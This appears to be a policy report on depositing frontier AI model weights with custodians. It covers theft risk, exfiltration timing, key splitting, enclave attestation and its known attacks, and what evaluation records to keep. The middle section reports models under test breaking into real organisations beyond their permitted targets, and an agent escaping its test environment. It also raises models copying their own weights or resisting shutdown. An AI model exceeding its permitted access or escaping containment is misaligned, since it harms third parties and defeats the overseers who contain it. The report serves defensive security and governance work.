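Instructions and examples in the prompt can change a test score considerably. In Schnabl and colleagues' comparison, the 16-bit Llama model answered 58.9 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly with no examples in the prompt. Its published score, from prompts with five worked examples, was 66.7 percent, and the paper attributes the gap to prompting. A developer could also give its public service standing instructions that the testers never saw.

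Tools can matter even more. A model that can only write text might describe how to break into a network, while the same model with a web browser and permission to run programs might do it. If testers examined the model only without these tools, a matching hash would not show how risky it is with them. Filters can make a dangerous model look safe in a test, because a separate program blocks its worst answers. Testers should therefore record which tools and filters were on, and preferably repeat the test with the filters off.

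The signed record that contains the weights could also include the settings, filters and tool descriptions. But a developer may adjust its instructions every week, and each change would produce a new hash. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test and which need only a note in the log.

Numerical compression also complicates this check, because it changes the weights while the product's name stays the same. A developer may test a model at 16 bits per weight and serve it at eight or four to save money. The hashes of the two versions will not match, yet the developer can truthfully say that they are the same model with its numbers rounded.

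Whether the rounding matters depends on what investigators want to know. Converting two of the models in Solberg's study to whole-number arithmetic changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points. Either version would do to assess the model's overall ability. But Sable's main test model chose a different next token about once in every seven positions after conversion, so an investigator trying to reproduce one harmful answer could easily fail with the wrong version.

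Schnabl and colleagues' system can compress a model inside an enclave and sign a record that the small version came from the large one. They suggest a developer could have the small version audited and offer the large one to the public. This calls for caution because the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the knowledge test, although it also had less room for text. It would be safer to test and deposit the exact version that users receive, and to keep the original with it.

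## How much does another holder add to the risk of theft?

A custodian with a readable copy of a model gives thieves a second place to steal it from. The added risk depends mostly on how well the custodian guards that copy. Several organisations with strong reasons to be careful have lost secrets of this kind.

### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 3 percent chance of stealing it from a custodian. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of either. If the two risks are independent:

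Chance that both holders keep the model safe: 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506
Chance of at least one theft: 1 − 0.9506 = 0.0494, or 4.94 percent

The deposit more than doubles the yearly risk of theft. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would rise from about 18 percent to about 40 percent, although a ten-year-old model would be worth much less to a thief.

The combined risk depends less on whether the thefts are independent than on the custodian's own security. If thieves never robbed both holders in the same year, the combined risk would be 5 percent. If every theft from the developer came with a theft from the custodian, perhaps because both used the same faulty software, it would be 3 percent. If the custodian's yearly risk were 0.3 percent, the combined risk would be 2.29 percent, barely more than the developer's risk alone.

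A custodian with many depositors also makes it more likely that many models will be stolen in the same year. If ten developers each have a 2 percent annual risk of theft and guard their models separately, there is almost no chance that all ten models will be stolen in one year. If a single custodian keeps copies of all ten in one vault, that chance could be as high as 3 percent. The vault would also attract more capable thieves, so a custodian that could keep the risk at 3 percent with one model might not with ten. Separate vaults would help, as would encrypting each deposit and splitting its key among several holders.

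### How long a theft takes

A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4 hours 27 minutes

An intruder who started at midnight could finish before the staff arrived. A thief willing to accept slightly worse answers could first compress the weights from 16 bits to four, which would cut the time to just over an hour. A limit on outgoing data changes this completely:

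| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a compressed version of 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 hours 27 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 15 months |

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and fairly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work. The concern about legitimate work applies less to a custodian. A developer has to send answers to millions of users, but a custodian might send out only an occasional test report. A limit of one megabit per second would still let it send about 40 pages of plain text each second.

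The network limit should be in the hardware, since an intruder who controls a machine's software could switch off a software limit. Neither kind of limit prevents an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

### How other organisations lost their secrets

In 2011 attackers broke into the security company RSA and stole secrets that protected its customers' networks. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. The attackers e-mailed a malicious spreadsheet to RSA employees, and they reached the SecurID data after one employee opened it. A few months later RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the intruders. RSA offered to replace customers' tokens,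 and its parent company put the cost of dealing with the breach at $66 million.

The attackers stole the seeds from RSA, a supplier, to help them break into a better-defended company. Attackers could similarly target a custodian to get an AI developer's weights. RSA could make the stolen seeds useless by issuing new tokens, but a developer has no equivalent way to make stolen weights useless.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost hacking tools, which are closer to model weights. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. In April 2017 it released one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. Criminals and state hackers soon built the tool into two programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. According to figures cited by RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150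 countries, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage.

The NSA made these tools for its own use, so it was not holding them for someone else. But like weights, the tools worked for anyone who had a copy, and nobody could recall them. The public still does not know whether an insider or an outside hacker took them. Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA access to every frontier model before release. The theft shows that the agency's expertise in computer security does not guarantee that it could keep those models from being stolen.

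In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND cites this leak and the 2023 leak of a Meta model as evidence that models among the most capable of their time had leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice.

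Mistral's case is the closest of the three to a failed escrow. A second organisation had a legitimate copy of the weights, and one of its employees released them without breaking into anything. Mistral suffered little because the model was old and, by Mensch's account, the company had shared it quite freely. A custodian's leak of this year's best model would be far more serious.

### Incidents at AI companies' suppliers in 2026

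AI developers rely on outside companies for training data, testing and other work, and several of these companies had security failures in 2026. None of the incidents described here is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights, but they show how a custodian might fail.

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code collected login credentials and affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, although its discoverers had it removed within hours. A criminal group then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. If that is true, the thieves took up to twice as much data as a two-terabyte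 model contains.

Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included details of customers' secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A custodian could suffer the same kind of attack through any program it installs, even if its own engineers make no mistakes. Keeping deposits on machines that never download software from the internet would be safer.

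In April, unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to only about 40 organisations because of its skill at hacking. One member of a private chat group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group combined that person's access with information stolen from Mercor to guess where the model was. The group reportedly used the model for about two weeks without attempting any cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems had been affected.

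The incident was unauthorised use of the model rather than theft of its weights. The model stayed on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could still monitor the users and cut off their access. But the incident weakens the assumption that breaches are independent, because information stolen from one supplier helped strangers get in through another.

The failures at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, were different. Its tests ask a model to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One simulated company also had the same name as a real website, and some models attacked the real one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July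 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and nobody had noticed it until the review.

OpenAI disclosed a similar incident at Irregular on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these incidents to the same underlying problem and reports no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or data.

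The case is weak evidence that Irregular would lose a set of weights, because the models attacked outsiders but nobody stole the models, and Anthropic's test machines had no access to its sensitive systems. It does show how a vault might fail, since two expert organisations believed for about three months that an open connection was closed. Irregular's chief executive had co-written RAND's report on protecting weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A custodian should regularly try to send data out of its own vault instead of assuming that it can't.

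The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, also had trouble. It had deliberately allowed internet access during a test that began on 25 July, and models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. That was much faster than at Irregular. Still, the three days between the start of the test and detection would be long enough to copy a two-terabyte model 16 times over a one-gigabit connection.

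A custodian that runs deposited models has to contain them as well as keep thieves out. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked whether the company expected more capable models to try to copy their own weights or resist shutdown. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so configuring a system correctly may not be enough to contain a model. A model stored on a disconnected drive poses no such danger, so a custodian should run a model only when necessary.

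### What adequate protection would require

In a 2024 study, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a developer wants to stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login check besides the password; a log of access to sensitive files |
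| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Machines used only for weights; approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
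| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

A custodian needs at least the same security level as its depositors. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. If a developer were at SL4 and its custodian at SL2, a thief would choose the custodian. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others doubted that anything would seriously hinder the most capable states.

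In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed rules. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft standard would confine all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in a more restricted area of that network called a weight enclave, which is a group of machines in one building, unlike the processor enclaves described earlier. Hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave the enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be practical. Each organisation would set the exact limit according to the size of its models.

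Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The rooms would be shielded against radio signals, and nobody could bring in a phone or other wireless device. The machines in the weight enclave would run only software that the organisation had tested and signed.

Weight enclaves in different buildings could not have a direct network connection, so anything too large for the data limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues worry that this rule could prevent training one model across several sites. The rule would be much less of a problem for escrow, because if a custodian received a hundred deposits a year, couriers would deliver only about two a week. The keys could travel separately.

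Opening a deposit would be more awkward. The draft bans interactive programming inside a weight enclave, so an accident investigator could not see one result and immediately try another idea. The custodian would have to test and sign each new program first. The delay would probably be acceptable in an investigation that lasts months, but the custodian would need staff who could review unfamiliar test programs quickly.

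RAND's outline of SL5 also conflicts with escrow more directly. It calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way to access the weights or recover their keys, and escrow exists to provide one. A developer might therefore have to choose between fully meeting RAND's top level and depositing a copy that others could one day open.

### Could an independent custodian afford this?

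Thiergart and colleagues give no cost figures, but a rough calculation suggests that guarding a vault would not be the main expense. Keeping two guards on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time employees after allowing for holidays and illness. At an illustrative $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. Ten developers sharing that cost would each pay $200,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

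The custodian would also need a specially built facility, security engineers and a way to vet its staff. It would probably need public funding or compulsory fees, because few developers would volunteer to pay for escrow that mainly benefits regulators and courts. Irregular, a specialist company in this field, raised $80 million in September 2025, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), but it has paying customers who want its tests.

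Running the models securely would be harder than storing them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's current AI chips rely on the machine's main processor for some of their protection, and that the makers of commercial chips do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. Neither a custodian nor a developer could fully meet the draft today, however much it spent. A custodian could come much closer if it stored encrypted drives and ran a model only on the rare occasions when someone opened a deposit.

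Even a well-funded custodian may be unable to vet its staff adequately on its own. The draft leaves open whether private background checks are good enough for SL5 or whether governments would have to help, and RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community. A custodian that relied on a government to clear its staff would be less independent of that government, which matters if the government might want to open a deposit early.

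### Sealed storage at the developer's site

The developer could instead keep the deposit on its own premises, in a locked room that it cannot enter alone. Its staff would save an encrypted copy of the checkpoint to a drive in front of the custodian's inspectors, who would check the hash, seal the drive in a safe and take the key. Cameras and surprise visits would show whether anyone had tampered with the seal. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras similarly to monitor material that stays in a country's own plants.

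Keeping the escrowed weights on a sealed, encrypted drive in a safe at the developer's site would add less risk of theft than keeping them in a separate vault. The developer's guards would protect both copies, and someone who had already broken in would have little reason to attack the encrypted drive when the working copy was on the servers. If the drive added an illustrative 0.2 percent to the developer's 2 percent annual risk of theft, the total would be about 2.2 percent, compared with 4.94 percent with the separate vault.

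The sealed drive would give weaker protection against the developer itself. A broken seal shows that someone tampered with the deposit but does not restore the file, and a fire could destroy both copies. The developer could also lock the inspectors out, as RegisterFly did when ICANN's employees came for its customer data. If the developer went bankrupt, its landlord or creditors might control the building. The FDA refused to let drug makers store their own reserve samples for a similar reason, although the makers would have had free access to those samples.

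An on-site safe therefore suits a current model at a developer that is still in business and obeys court orders. The drive could move to an outside vault when the developer retired the model, or earlier if the company got into financial trouble. The agreement would have to define "financial trouble" by something an outsider can check, such as a missed debt payment, because a failing company may hide its problems until it is too late to move the drive.

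### Who pays if the deposited copy is stolen?

Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

This duty falls on developers, so depositing a copy may not end it. If a developer voluntarily chose a custodian with poor security, Illinois could argue that the choice broke the law. The developer would have a better defence if a federal law had required the deposit and named the custodian. An escrow law should settle this in advance, or one government could punish developers for the leak of a copy that another government ordered them to hand over.

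After a theft, it may be hard to prove whose copy leaked, because the developer's and custodian's copies are identical. The developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy's weights. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried such a watermark. But marking the weights changes their hash, so the custodian's copy would no longer match the one the testers examined. The testers would have to record the hash before the developer added the mark, and an auditor would have to confirm that nothing else had changed.

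Even a clear verdict against the custodian might not produce much money. A non-profit with a vault and a few dozen employees could not repay the cost of training a frontier model, let alone compensate the victims of a major cyberattack. It would want a contract that capped its liability, and insurers might refuse to cover much more. If the custodian were a US government agency, victims could sue for negligence only where Congress had allowed it. When the government requires the deposit, the fairest arrangement would be for the government to cover losses above the custodian's insurance, which would also give it a reason to insist on good security.

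The agreement also needs a deadline for reporting a suspected theft. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had put the model on sale. In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked Meta exactly when it had first detected the activity and when it had warned the affected organisations. If a holder reported a theft within a day, the developer could warn the companies whose software the stolen model could be used to attack.

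## Can a custodian hold weights that it cannot use?

A custodian can hold weights that it cannot use if it stores only the encrypted file and a different organisation guards the key. While the deposit stays closed, this removes most of the risk of a second copy, because a thief would need both the file and the key. It is difficult to protect the key from theft, loss and accidental disclosure, and then to use the weights without exposing them.

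### Keeping the key somewhere else

A typical encryption key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whatever the size of the file. The developer would create a random key, encrypt the checkpoint with it, send the encrypted two-terabyte file to the custodian and send the key to someone else. The developer could keep a copy of the key without adding much risk, since it already has the unencrypted weights.

Everything then depends on a very small secret, and a limit on outgoing data does not protect small secrets. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief would need five years to copy two terabytes, but for the key:

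256 bits ÷ 100,000 bits per second = 0.00256 seconds

A dishonest employee could also copy the key onto a slip of paper. Whoever holds the key should keep it off any network and let no one person access it alone.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the basic dilemma of storing a key. A key kept in one well-guarded place is hard to steal, but a single breakdown or death can make it inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem but gives thieves more places to try. Encrypting the key with a second key doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the second key must also be stored somewhere.

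The Clipper chip's designers split each key into two shares and required both to recover it, so losing either share would have made the other useless. Shamir's method lets the designer choose how many shares to create and how many are needed to recover the key.

### Splitting a key with a straight line

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person splitting the key draws a straight line that starts at a height of 42 and picks its slope at random, say 5. Each holder receives the height of the line at a different distance from the start:

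First holder: 42 + 5 × 1 = 47
Second holder: 42 + 5 × 2 = 52
Third holder: 42 + 5 × 3 = 57

Two points are enough to determine a straight line. If the first and third holders combine their points, they find that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. Going back one step from the first holder's 47 gives the key, 42.

A single holder has only one point, and a line through one point can have any slope. The share 47 fits a key of 42 with a slope of 5, a key of 40 with a slope of 7, or a key of 10 with a slope of 37. Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A holder with one share then learns nothing about the key, however fast their computer is. To require three holders instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

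The holders can also change their shares without changing the key. A new line from 42 with a slope of 11 gives shares of 53, 64 and 75. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 47, and later the second holder's new share, 64, would calculate the wrong key, 30. The holders must destroy their old shares for this to work, because any two old shares still give the right key.

Whoever splits the key could hand out shares that do not combine into one key. Cryptographers have designed splitting methods that let holders check for this without revealing their shares, but even consistent shares can produce a key to a worthless file. Rehearsing the recovery at the time of deposit would test both the shares and the file. The holders would rebuild the key on a disconnected machine, decrypt the file, compare its hash with the one the testers recorded, and wipe the machine.

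### How many holders should have to agree?

Suppose that each of three holders has a 5 percent chance in a year of having its share stolen and, separately, a 5 percent chance of losing it. If these events are independent and any two shares are enough, the chance that thieves get the key is:

Exactly two shares stolen: 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.007125
All three stolen: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125
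Total: 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent

The chance of losing the key is the same, because the holders can no longer rebuild it once two shares are gone. Other rules give very different results:

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of the three holders to act is a better compromise than requiring all three. A three-of-three rule would protect better against theft, which cannot be undone, whereas a lost key destroys only a spare copy. But it would carry a 14.3 percent chance of loss each year, so more than half of all deposits would be impossible to open within five years. Under a two-of-three rule, if one holder reports a lost share, the other two can rebuild the key and issue a new set. With five holders, any three of whom can act, the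 risks of theft and loss both fall to about 0.1 percent.

Replacing the shares regularly matters more the longer the weights are held. If the holders keep the same shares for ten years, a thief has about a 35 percent chance of collecting two of them. If they replace the shares every year, and each theft yields only that year's share, the chance over the decade is about 7 percent.

The thief also needs the encrypted file. If the annual risk of theft from the custodian is 3 percent, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of losing both file and key in the same year is about 0.02 percent. The total risk would then rise from the developer's own 2 percent to 2.02 percent, compared with 4.94 percent if the custodian held a readable copy.

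These figures are too optimistic if one event can affect several holders. Suppose all three use the same software to store their shares, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it exposes all three shares. The chance that thieves get the key rises from 0.7 to about 1.7 percent. Moving to five holders with the same software would still leave it at about 1.1 percent, so it would be better to keep three holders and have each use different software. They should also avoid sharing a cloud company, a building or a contractor. A government could also obtain several shares at once by ordering every holder in its territory to hand them over.

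### The Bybit theft

Requiring several key holders to approve an action offers little protection if they all rely on the same screen to see what they are approving. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. Bybit had kept the funds in a "cold wallet", whose keys stay offline, and at least three people had to sign each transfer.

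Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how the thieves got around this rule. The signers reviewed transfers on a web page run by another company, Safe. The thieves took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code. The page worked normally for everyone else, but when Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, it sent their signing devices a different request, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The security firm Sygnia found that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's systems two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

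The required number of signers approved the wrong transfer, so the thieves did not need to steal their keys. Bybit (2025) reported that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself.

A commentator cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faults the signers for not checking the full details on their devices. The criticism is fair, but the check would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues point out that the details were long strings of characters that people cannot easily read. The most important change was in a field that is normally 0 but had been set to 1, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request with the same setting a month earlier.

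Key holders in an escrow scheme could fall for the same trick. They might see a request to send their shares to the custodian's test machine, while altered software sent the shares to a thief. Rivas and colleagues think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that allowed only the few operations Bybit needed and described them in readable words. They also suggest automatically checking each transaction against preset rules.

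Escrow suits these precautions because the holders need to approve only one kind of request. A small device could display the name of the model, the machine that will receive the key and the court order number. Each holder could then call the court on a phone number it already had. An exchange makes too many transfers to do this easily for each one, but a key holder might receive one request a year.

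### Giving the key to a machine instead of a person

Anyone who receives a complete key can copy it. The holders could instead release the key only to an enclave that runs approved software, so that no person sees it.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside enclaves, published an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that OPAQUE designed it for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines, sometimes because the model has to stay in their country. If a developer sends its weights to such a customer, only a contract stops the customer from copying them.

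The manifest is a file that identifies the encrypted weights and lists the software that may open them, each version by its hash. The developer and the custodian both sign it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The machine that wants to run the model asks a key broker, a service operated by the custodian, for a challenge. This is a value that works only once.
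2. The machine creates a temporary public key, which others can use to send it messages that only it can read. Its processor then signs an attestation that ties together the challenge, the temporary key and a hash of the running software. The broker can require evidence from the AI chip as well.
3. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked them, that the challenge is fresh and that the software is on the approved list.
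4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary key and sends it to the machine.

The challenge prevents a thief from reusing an old attestation, and the temporary key prevents a thief from relaying another machine's attestation to get the model's key. The machine must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

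OPAQUE says it has carried out this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Much less evidence is public. The reference software passes all 91 cases in the standard's test, but the test uses invented certificates instead of evidence from real chips and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The public demonstration runs the broker and the machine as one ordinary program, with a placeholder key and no model. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key to the approved software and refused a modified version. This is useful evidence that the rules work as written, but it does not show that they would stop a thief with access to the hardware.

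Approving a program also does not make it safe. If the approved software has a function that exports the weights, an enclave will run it. Someone therefore has to read the code before approving it.

An escrow scheme would have to change the standard in two ways. In OPAQUE's design the custodian runs the broker, so a custodian that also stored the file would have everything it needed to use the weights. Instead, three outside key holders could each run a broker and send their shares separately to the enclave, where the key would be rebuilt. If they used different software, an attacker attempting a Bybit-style deception would have to fool at least two of them.

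The standard also lets the developer withdraw access later. This is sensible when the other party is a customer, but in escrow it would let a developer lock out the people investigating it. The developer should sign the policy at deposit and have no power to cancel it afterwards. The policy will still need to change, because every software update produces a new hash and the approved chips will eventually go out of production. The agreement has to name someone who can approve new hashes and chips if the developer no longer exists.

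### Breaking into an enclave

A broker can rely on an attestation only if the processor keeps its signing key secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server by placing a home-made device between the processor and its memory and recording the encrypted data that passed between them. The same data always produced the same encrypted pattern, which allowed them to recover the key. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but this device, built with secondhand parts, cost less than $1,000.

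With the stolen key, the team could sign attestations for an unprotected machine. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A broker that followed all four steps correctly could have sent them a model's key because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whoever uses the signing key.

The attack also partly worked against AMD's latest server processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, lists two more physical attacks from 2025 and 2026. Intel has said an update cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors.

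Some attacks require no physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from the first AMD processors with this type of enclave. An attacker who controls the rest of the server's software can then forge attestations for any version of the processor's internal software, including versions with the latest security fixes. The paper demonstrates the attack on one generation of chips, so a broker could protect itself by refusing that generation.

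Physical attacks are a particular problem because the custodian's own staff can open the server, so an enclave in the custodian's building does not by itself stop a dishonest custodian from using the weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. An escrow agreement could go a little further by having the developer and the custodian choose a server together, seal its case and put only its processors on the approved list. People from both organisations would watch the server while it ran a deposited model. If the developer had gone out of business, a key holder could take its place.

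The weights are also less well protected inside an AI chip than on the way to it. Nvidia's system encrypts data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, and between the chips themselves, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This helps with large models, which the GPU enclaves of 2025 could not split across several chips. But *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's memory. The chip controls which programs may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow the model down too much, because the chip reads the weights repeatedly. A flaw in the access controls could therefore expose the whole model.

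The best protection against all these attacks is to open deposits rarely. If investigators used a deposited model for two weeks in ten years, the weights would be exposed for about 0.4 percent of the ten years.

### Could chips lock the developer's copy too?

The key holders protect only the deposited weights, and the developer still has a readable copy on its own servers. A proposal called model locking would protect that copy too, by encrypting the weights from the start.

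*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would encrypt any weights leaving the chip, so a thief who copied the files would get only encrypted weights. The developer could still train and test the model on those chips, but it could not run the model elsewhere or publish it without a key from an outside body, such as a regulator or a treaty organisation. Several parties might have to agree before that body could release the key.

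No chip maker is publicly known to have built this. The proposal estimates that the research will take another one to five years and that chips would need adapting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one design for suitable hardware, which would depend on a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a supervising processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a related idea, weights that only certain chips can decrypt, would probably not withstand physical attacks without much stronger hardware.

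Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that locking would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally, since the model has to run on the developer's own chips. Locking would mainly control who else could have the model and when the developer could release it.

Locking would also make losing a key more serious. When the holders lose the key to an ordinary deposit, the developer can make another deposit from its own copy. The developer of a locked model might have no readable copy, and could lose the model altogether once the chips that could run it wore out. A 0.7 percent annual chance of loss is acceptable for a spare, but few developers would accept it for the only copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

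## How should training logs and evaluation records be kept?

An investigator can find out what a model can do from its weights, but needs the records to find out what the developer knew when it released the model. Old records can also reveal things nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic discovered Claude's break-ins at real organisations only because it still had records of the test runs, some of them three months old.

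### What another team needs to repeat a test

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a simulated company network. Another team that wanted to repeat the test would need:

- the hash of the weights that the developer tested;
- the exact prompts, including any standing instructions;
- the tools the model could use, and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps;
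- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words;
- the number of attempts, and the limits on time and computing for each;
- the raw outputs, meaning everything the model wrote and every command it gave;
- the scoring code;
- the runs that crashed or that the testers threw out, with the reason;
- any changes to the plan, with their dates.

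The number of attempts can reverse the conclusion. If the model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, a team that tries once will almost certainly report that it cannot do the task. For a team that tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent

Crashed runs can make a success rate ambiguous without the reader noticing. If a model completes 15 of 100 tasks but the test software crashes during 40 others, its success rate is 15 percent if the crashes count as failures and 25 percent if they are excluded. Either figure is defensible if the report states how it treated the crashes.

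Raw outputs are probably the most valuable item on the list, because they let someone correct a scoring mistake without running the model again. Many tests use one AI model to grade another's answers. If the grader wrongly marked dangerous instructions as harmless, a better grader can rescore the old answers. The files are also small enough to keep. If each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had produced a million tokens, or roughly four megabytes of text, the whole set would total about 564 gigabytes, little more than a quarter of a two-terabyte checkpoint.

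Avin, Belfield and colleagues pointed out in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that other industries had clear standards for what to record during development and that AI mostly did not. Researchers have since filled part of this gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to describe their prompts, sampling settings, tools, scaffolding and resource limits. But it covers published reports, and a brief description of the prompts is not enough to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) instead uses an automatic check for the fields needed to rerun a test. For an ordinary test, it requires only the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. For AI agents, it also requires the test software, the plan and the limits. A program can run this check on thousands of results, but it can't tell whether the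 entries are true.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with published weights. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Developers had rerun the competing models under one setup in only eight reports, and only eight included any test by an outsider. A custodian should therefore ask where each score came from, since the depositor may have no records for the scores it copied.

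### Registering the plan and chaining the log

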